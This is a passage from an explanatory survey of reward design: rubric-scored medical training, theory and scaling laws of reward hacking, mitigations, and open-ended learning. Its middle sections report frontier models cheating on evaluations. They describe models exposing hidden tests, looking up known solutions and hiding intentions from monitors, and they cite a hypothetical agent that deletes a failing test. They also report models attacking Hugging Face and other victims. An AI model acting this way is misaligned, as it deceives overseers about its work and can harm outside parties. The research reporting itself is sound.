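The scorers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the scorer gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as recommending cool water without specifying 20 minutes. In the second, it credited something the answer only implied. For example, if it treated "keep an eye on it" as advice about when to see a doctor, answer A's reward would rise from 0.45 to 0.69. In the third, it gave credit to answers that were only on the right topic or mentioned a related idea. The weak scorer made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions in each group were nearly the same.

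HealthBench scores confirmed that the later gains were not real improvements. The medical model trained with the weak scorer rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong scorer ended at 0.316.

A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training scorer's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when the panel's reward had peaked.

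### Better rubric scores, worse answers

The stronger scorer did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original medical model with those from the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B, and rate each answer from 1 to 7. The panel preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8 percent of the questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer for 78.4 percent without them.

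| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, such as facts, disclaimers or types of formatting. These criteria carried about 90 percent of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried less than 9 percent. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, some of them false. In the burn example, an answer that met all four criteria would earn the full reward even if it ran to three pages and gave the wrong advice about blisters. People writing a rubric can fairly easily list what an answer should contain, but not every false statement it might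 make.

This evidence is limited because the researchers ran each training setup only once. They also found a correlation between the rubrics' emphasis on content and the decline in quality, but didn't prove that one caused the other. The panel had no rubric for each question, but its instructions told it to count false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors, which may have made the decline look larger. Even so, all three panel members independently found the same pattern.

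### Scorers that make mistakes but still work

In the September study, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used 12 models as scorers to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions. Three leading models then graded the results with the rubrics. The table shows the largest model's results on difficult medical questions with some of the scorers.

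| Training scorer | Agreement with the leading models | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

A more accurate scorer did not always produce a better model. Gemma 4 26B disagreed with the leading models on about a fifth of the criteria, yet training with it gave one of the best results. On average across all three fields, its result was within about 1 point out of 100 of the best scorer's, and its grading cost almost 99 percent less than that of the leading models.

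Training with some scorers seriously harmed the models. When LFM2 24B scored the smallest model's answers, they shrank to about one token (a word or part of a word). Training with Qwen3 8B as the scorer made the largest model worse, although this scorer agreed with the leading models 77 percent of the time. The largest model was itself a Qwen3 8B, so it was learning from its own judgments. But the two smaller models also got worse with this scorer, so self-judging cannot fully explain the decline. The researchers did not find the cause.

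### Different errors and different tests

The kind of error may explain why these results differ. In the April coding experiments, Plesner and colleagues deliberately reversed the unit-test results for the whole group of answers to a problem, with probability p. On average this multiplies the learning signal by 1 − 2p, as with the judge who rewarded the wrong answer one time in five. With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, the final reward stayed within 1 point of normal training. At 30 percent the loss was about 2 points, and at 40 percent performance dropped substantially. These are averages over only a few runs, so the true losses could be somewhat larger.

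Averaging does not remove consistent errors. Suppose the scorer in the burn example always overlooks ice when an answer calls it "gentle cooling". The model can then keep recommending ice under that name without lowering its score, and further training will not correct this. The April experiments with reversed results did not include blind spots of this kind.

Random error cannot explain the September results, though, because those scorers were real language models with their own consistent weaknesses. The two studies' results differ mainly because the researchers measured success differently. The September study graded its models only with rubrics. By that standard, even the model trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak scorer improved, from 0.214 to 0.277 on HealthBench. The worst declines appeared when the panel judged answers without the rubrics, and the September study had no such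 test. Its models' answers to legal and financial questions did grow from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. The extra text may have been useful detail or the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Training time may also matter. The September study measured its medical models after about 100 steps and the others after about 50, while the weak scorer in the other study did no harm on HealthBench until after step 200. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, so this is only a possible explanation. The task matters too, because the researchers measured success in the coding experiments with real unit tests, which do not reward a program for being longer or seeming more complete.

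On this reading, the studies are compatible. An inexpensive scorer can be good enough to raise a model's rubric score, but a higher score does not show that the answers are better. A more general question, for every kind of proxy, is how far a policy can optimize a flawed reward before the results get worse.

### Words and their interpretation

Rubrics remove the need for a formula that defines a good medical answer. The weighted sum is a formula, but it contains nothing specific to medicine, and the best method in *Rubrics as Rewards* did not use it. The criteria are still a written objective in the ordinary sense because people can read them in advance, whereas the standards of a reward model fitted to comparisons exist only in its parameters.

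But the reward depends on the scorer as well as the criteria. A language model assigns the value of cⱼ, and the policy learns from that value even when it doesn't match what the developers meant. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same rubrics in their two medical runs and changed only the scorer, yet one run learned mostly false credits by the end and the other did not. Changing the scorer therefore changes the objective, even when the written criteria stay the same.

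A developer has to run the scorer to find out whether "put it under the tap for a while" counts as cooling a burn for 20 minutes, just as someone has to show the teacher an essay to learn her mark. Unlike the teacher, the scorer can mark millions of answers. It learned what words mean from text that people wrote, so developers can leave a great deal unsaid, but they cannot rely on it to penalise faults that the rubric never asks about. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria for checking whether statements were true made up only 3.6 percent of the weight. The researchers suggest adding more criteria against specific faults, but they have not yet tested whether this would stop the decline.

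## What happens when an imperfect objective is optimised hard

The boat that circled a lagoon learned from a hand-written score, and the medical models that padded their answers learned from scores that a language model gave using a rubric. In both cases, training raised the score while the results got worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective in a way that its designers did not want. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. We can't tell from the adage how far a proxy can be optimised before this happens, or whether some proxies are safe.

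### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make things worse. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ in training would raise the proxy but lower the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

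In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which she would like better, so her values and the reward are a hackable pair. If she rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the room she left out is worth no more to her than either room she rewarded.

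That holds only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose it can also act at random, and it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random half of the days. This is worth 1.5 a day to the owner and 0.5 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic, every day, is worth 1 to her and 1 under the proxy, so the worse policy now gets the higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the system can choose only among policies that are nearly the best under the proxy, or only among policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the designers do not have.

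A reward for one narrow task leaves out most of what people care about, so by this standard it is hackable with respect to their broader values. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable too. But under their definition, which they call arguably too strict, a reward is hackable if it misranks any two policies, even ones that training would never reach. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because it ranks clean dishes above solving climate change, even though training a dishwashing robot would never produce a policy that solves climate change.

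*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some reference policy, which excludes rewards that made no sense to begin with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is ordinary human play, the boat example meets this condition, because the boat raced worse than people who were trying to finish.

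### Gao and colleagues' laws of overoptimisation

Researchers would need an enormous number of human judgments to measure how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these comparisons, optimised policies against the proxies, and then scored those policies with the gold model.

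They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone: it writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured the distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores fitted two simple laws:

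best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.1, in the law for best-of-n. Proxy scores in the experiments rose roughly in proportion to d, so the table sets its proxy scores equal to d.

| Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

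The gold score peaks at d = 5. At d = 10 the answers are no better than with no optimisation, although the proxy score is twice what it was at d = 5. Best-of-n increases this distance very slowly, with d reaching about 2.4 with 1,000 answers and about 3.2 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their law from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more gently. Reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

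The two constants have different explanations. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean is then only 2 points above it in true quality, on average, because error accounts for the other half. True quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. It falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual answers. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. Gao and colleagues think that β mostly reflects mistakes of this kind.

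The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its gold model cannot reproduce every human failing. The raters who approved of a robot hand held in front of the camera misjudged what the robot had done. The experiment cannot capture that kind of error because it treats the gold model's scores as correct.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the laws to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit, and found the same rise and fall. The law for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

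Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the reference therefore helps only until K is about as large as log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8. This roughly doubles the useful range of K but raises the achievable gain by only 41 percent. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

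### Low error, high regret

Testing the reward model first and using it only if its error is small is not enough to avoid the decline. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. The paper belongs to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a programme that aims to find out mathematically when a learned reward is good enough to use.

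In an invented example, a coding agent faces a failing test. It can fix the bug, which is worth 1, admit that it is stuck, worth 0, or delete the test, worth −10. Before training, it fixes the bug half the time, deletes the test once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise admits that it is stuck. The reward model scores the fix and the admission correctly but gives deletion a score of 2, perhaps because no test fails afterwards.

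The untrained agent deletes the test once in 10,000 attempts, and each deletion produces an error of 12 points, so the average error on its data is only 0.0012. A sample of 5,000 attempts has a 61 percent chance of containing no deletions, in which case the measured error is exactly zero. But training makes deletion common. The policy that maximises this reward deletes the test every time, and its regret is 11.

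### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual protection is the KL penalty from RLHF. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy weights each option's original probability by e^(r/λ), as in the derivation of DPO. For the coding agent this gives:

| Penalty λ | Deletes the test | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
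| 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.81 | −7.96 |

A strong penalty lets the agent learn to fix more bugs and keeps deletions rare. Somewhere below 0.5 the true value starts to fall, but the reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score has no reason to stop.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty helped no more than early stopping would have. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Early stopping requires a measure other than the proxy to detect when performance has peaked, and sometimes performance is best before training starts. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it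 could satisfy by copying a suggested answer, which was right only 30 percent of the time. The proxy score rose to 0.959 while the share of correct answers fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. In two of three runs, the best version of the model was the one before any training. A KL penalty ten times as strong slowed the decline, but the model still ended up copying the suggested answer 42 percent of the time.

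KL penalties also have a theoretical weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy tails, meaning that extremely high scores are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the reference model produces an answer with a mistaken score of 1,000 once in a million attempts. If the policy produces it once in a thousand attempts instead, the average reward rises by about 1 and the KL divergence by only about 0.006. If the reference model produces an answer with a mistaken score of a million once in a trillion attempts, a policy that produces it once in a million attempts also raises the average reward by about 1, but the divergence rises by only about 0.00001. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence, while the true quality of its answers stays the same.

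If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the KL penalty works, and weakening it lets true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. But they think the errors are probably not independent of quality, so they do not believe the KL penalty alone explains why RLHF has worked so far. Capping the reward would rule out the extreme case, but it would not help the coding agent, whose faulty reward was only 2.

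### Ensembles, fresh labels and penalties for cheating

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately. The software can give each answer the lowest of their scores, so an answer must score well with every model to be rewarded highly. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. Ensembles help when the models score unfamiliar behaviour differently. If none of them has seen a deleted test in training and all have learned to reward passing, they will all score the deletion too highly. Even separately trained judges can make the same mistakes, as with the deceptive answers that also fooled judges not used in training.

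Fresh labels correct the mistake at its source, because people or programs judge what the policy does now. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers divide the training into k equal stages and fit a new reward model for each, the law for reinforcement learning gains a term, β·d·log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score is back to zero at a distance of about 7.4 with one stage, but would be about 5.1 there with four. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it.

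In the arithmetic experiment, a method that combined the reward model with fresh true checks on about 5 percent of answers reached 98.1 percent accuracy, the same as checking every answer. It used 1,288 checks during training instead of 25,600, but training the reward model had already taken 4,096 labels. A method that used about the same total number of true checks without a reward model learned only slightly more slowly, so most of the benefit came from the true checks.

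Developers can also subtract points for behaviour they have caught. *TAP* (2026), a study of agents that should check before taking a risky action, multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8, but most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation. This happened because GRPO usually divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth causes damage and earns −1. The damaging attempt then counts as −2.65 and each of the others as +0.38. If the damaging attempt earns −100 instead, these figures stay the same because the spread grows with the penalty. When no attempt in a group goes wrong, training still favours acting without a check. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), an analysis of incentives, penalties that depend on an imperfect monitor can also replace open cheating with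 concealed cheating.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

The boat found the lagoon by trial and error. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent language models now often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose an exploit on purpose.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded,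 and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects similar findings from developers and evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking about 80 percent of the time on an early version of one set of tasks. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63 percent of the successful ones. When Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, blocked some of the commands its agents used to find answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands.

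In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and benchmarks) and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. The models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. Rogero points out that training continued during this time and so rewarded the exploits that worked.

The evidence that more capable models hack more often is mixed. Rogero describes one study that found this pattern in most models except OpenAI's, another that found it except in Anthropic's models, and a third that found the opposite. The differences may come from the tasks, since a model that behaves well on a standard task may start to cheat on a harder version.

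Some apparent hacking may be a misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that the test measured its "ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games without mentioning it. When Hoang replaced "ability" with "own reasoning", it used the engine in 1 of 10 games and lost the other 9. If the model took "ability" to include tools, it did not knowingly break a rule. But Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt, and a commenter objected that people who rely on an AI need to know beforehand which wording will work. Clearer instructions do not always help. In METR's tests from 2025, which Rogero reproduces, models hacked one task in 80 percent of attempts, both with and without a request not to cheat.

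METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It would worry more if a later model seemed to have stopped cheating, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Rogero cites research in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, and the models learned to hide their intentions but kept hacking.

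### Better graders or narrower systems

Developers have responded by making their graders harder to exploit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that grades code in a separate environment, removes files that could reveal the solution, and uses a language model to check passing code for cheating. Successful hacks earn zero reward. In the experiments in *Steering RL Training*, a monitor that always detected hacking stopped it, and the models wrote code at least as well as those trained where no hack was possible. Less accurate monitors also reduced hacking, but the models' code tended to get worse as the monitor's accuracy fell.

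This is the best evidence for the view that better graders will be enough, but that perfect monitor had access to the truth. *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI-written code for graphics processors, shows how much a careful grader can miss. In one task, the test data contained so many roads of length zero that every shortest route had length zero, and four models exploited this. In another, five models used a shortcut that worked only on unusually convenient inputs. More realistic inputs eliminated nearly all of these exploits. But when the researchers examined 67 solutions that had passed, they reproduced 56 bugs on inputs the grader had not tried.

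Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human comparisons, expects better graders to help only for a while. At the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In an interview that month, summarised by the host in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that fixing reward hacks and improving graders would help for the next few generations of models. He gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His forecast is his own judgment and goes well beyond what any of these experiments measured, but they do support his point about grading. Every grader that worked had some way of checking the truth, which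 gets harder as models take on work that people cannot easily check.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames these behaviours on the way developers repeatedly retrain one general model to score well on imperfect measures such as user approval and benchmark results. He suspects that each round of retraining distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, and calls the result "distorted intelligence". He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He recommends systems confined to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, with simpler metrics that are harder to game.

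This proposal's case for limiting what a system can do is stronger than its case for using a simple metric. Skalse and colleagues also suggest such limits, and an agent without internet access cannot attack Hugging Face. But a simple metric can be very easy to game. For example, the cleaning robot could neglect the other rooms if its owner rewarded it only for cleaning the attic. The score in CoastRunners was also simple, and the agent gamed it by driving its boat in circles. This hurt nobody because the agent could only drive a boat in a game.

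## Systems that generate their own goals, tasks and rewards

Once an agent has mastered a boat-racing game, somebody has to find it another game if it is to keep learning. Some researchers have therefore built systems that generate their own goals, tasks or reward functions and learn from those. A system that can generate endless tasks still needs some way of choosing among them, even though it seems at first to refute the claim that training needs a goal specified in advance.

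### Open-endedness

Loosely, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by adding an observer that tries to predict the series of artifacts the system produces, such as designs, proofs or policies. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

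Novelty means that harder artifacts always lie ahead. For any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always helps. If t′ lies between t and T, then

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose an engineering student studies a series of aircraft designed by a machine and tries to predict later designs. After she has studied ten, her error is 2 for the eleventh and 6 for the twentieth, so the later design is harder for her to predict. After she has studied nineteen, her error for the twentieth is only 3, so she has learned from the additional designs. If both patterns continue, the machine is open-ended for her. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which learns nothing from the designs, or for an alien who already knows all about aircraft.

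A television showing random static fails the test because it stops being novel. Once the observer has learned that every dot is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the current one. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays novel, but it also fails because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

A system with a fixed objective can still meet this definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although its training rewarded only winning at Go, because its successive policies kept surprising human players, who could also learn from them. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, showed little new after about a month of training.

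Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce novel and learnable policies forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure useful information, using the bit-equivalent of a reward level, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action that achieves that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

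Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to a machine with infinitely many switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward. These amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 percent of the switches are worth turning on. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches at once, but it sees only a noisy total. The environment is open-ended because the agent can always find another good switch, but needs more information to do so. A machine with 1,000 buttons is not open-ended, however large its rewards, because about 10 bits are enough to identify the best button.

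The two definitions require people to supply different things. Zhu and Van Roy assume that the environment already has a reward, while Hughes and colleagues assume an observer whose choice of loss determines which features of an artifact matter.

### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the goal from selection altogether. In the main experiment, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of these networks, selects some, and makes altered copies of them. Selection usually favours networks whose robots finish close to the exit, but novelty search favours those whose robots finish where few others have.

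The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two finishing positions. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 2 units away has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. If they had finished 10, 11 and 13 units away, its novelty would be 130, and its network would be much more likely to reproduce.

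| Selection rule | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Most novel finishing position | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |

Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as the usual rule of selecting for closeness to the exit. In the harder maze, the usual rule worked no better than selecting at random.

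The harder maze has dead ends that are close to the exit but walled off from it, so a robot that drives into one scores well. The real route leads away from the exit at first, so robots that start along it score badly, and the algorithm discards their networks before any descendant can reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. With novelty search, finishing in a dead end earns a lower score once several robots have done so, and the first robot to turn a new corner scores highly wherever the corner leads.

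They found a similar effect with a two-legged robot. Rewarding distance can favour falling forwards as far as possible, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, and once those run out, the robot has to stay on its feet to do something new. The robots that novelty search produced walked significantly further than those selected for distance.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison in a still more deceptive maze. Selecting for closeness to the exit solved it in none of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and surprise search in 67. Surprise search rewards behaviour that departs from a prediction based on earlier generations.

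However, the success of novelty search depends on the environment. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer walls of the harder maze, robots could score highly for novelty by driving off into the empty space in new directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the exit did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

### Curiosity and learning progress

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this idea, usually called curiosity or intrinsic motivation. The agent receives a reward for what it experiences, whether or not that helps with any task. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews the main proposals. One is to reward the agent for visiting situations it has rarely encountered. Another is to reward it for encountering things it predicts badly, but then the agent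 keeps seeking out random static, which it can't learn to predict. This is known as the noisy TV problem. A common remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself.

Here is how the two rules treat an agent that can watch three things, with invented numbers for its prediction error.

| What the agent watches | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
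|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A juggler | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching the static. If it is rewarded for improving its predictions instead, it watches the juggler until its predictions can't get any better and the reward stops.

Progress can also mean a rising success rate at a task, or better compression. To measure compression, the software adds the length of the model to the length of all the data as encoded by the model, and rewards any decrease in the total. A discovery that makes the model 1,000 bits longer but the encoded data 5,000 bits shorter earns a reward of 4,000.

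All these measures are of little help in planning, because they can be calculated only after the agent has done the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore asked whether past progress predicts future progress. Under certain assumptions about how data arise, they proved that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments with three simple kinds of computer supported this. An agent could use such a rule to decide when to give up on a subject, but not to judge whether the subject was worth studying.

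### Generated environments

A curious agent can explore only what its world contains, so it eventually runs out of new things to explore. Other systems generate the world as well. POET (2019) keeps a population of obstacle courses for simulated walking robots and pairs each course with an agent. It makes new courses by slightly altering old ones, and keeps those that differ from earlier courses and are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It also occasionally moves agents between courses. Hughes and colleagues report that agents trained this way learned to cross terrain that they could not learn to cross by training on it directly, because skills from one course helped them with another. POET runs out of new challenges once an agent can cross every terrain that the course generator can describe.

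PAIRED, from 2020, selects environments by regret, which is a rival agent's return minus the learner's return in the same environment. A generator builds the environments and receives this difference as its reward. If a maze has no exit, both agents score 0 and the generator gets nothing, whereas a generator rewarded simply for the learner's failure would build such mazes. If the maze is trivial, both agents score 10 and the generator again gets nothing. If the rival scores 10 and the learner 3, the generator gets 7. It is therefore rewarded for building mazes that are solvable but that the learner has not mastered, and the learner trains to close the gap.

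In practice, the software has to estimate regret, and randomness can distort the estimate. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that subtract an agent's average return from the highest known return. If a task awards 10 points or nothing on a coin toss, the highest return is 10 and the average is 5. The estimated regret therefore stays at 5 however long the agent trains, and the method keeps choosing the task even though the agent can't learn anything from it.

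### Tasks that a language model finds interesting

A task can be possible, new and teachable but still not worth doing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly different ways. Formulas for novelty or diversity do not rule out such tasks, and optimising these formulas tends to produce behaviour that scores well but has little other value. OMNI instead uses a language model to assess which tasks are interesting, because the model was trained on a great deal of human writing about what people find interesting or boring.

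OMNI first computes learning progress for each task, roughly the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate. A language model is then given the tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. Suppose "make a pickaxe" has a progress of 0.2 and "collect 7 pieces of wood" has 0.3. Based on progress alone, the agent would spend 40 percent of its practice on the pickaxe. If the model labels the wood task boring, the pickaxe's share rises to 99.9 percent.

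Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were too hard for the agent. The boring tasks were mostly repeats, such as collecting several of the same thing. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time.

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
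|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

Focusing on interesting tasks even helped with the boring ones. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and telling a pickaxe from a seventh piece of wood is an easy test of whether a system can recognize what is interesting.

In a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the code that checked for success. Its checks were proxies and, as is usual with proxies, did not fully match the tasks as worded. One task was to slice a potato with a knife. The check required that the agent see the potato, then see the knife, and that the potato then be sliced, but not that the agent use the knife to slice it. Another task was to recognise the coffee machine, and the check required only that the machine be in view.

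*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method from tasks to whole environments, which a language model writes as code. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, point out that this works only with simulators that allow new environments to be created in code. They also report that *OMNI-EPIC* tried video models for judging whether an agent had succeeded and found them too unreliable.

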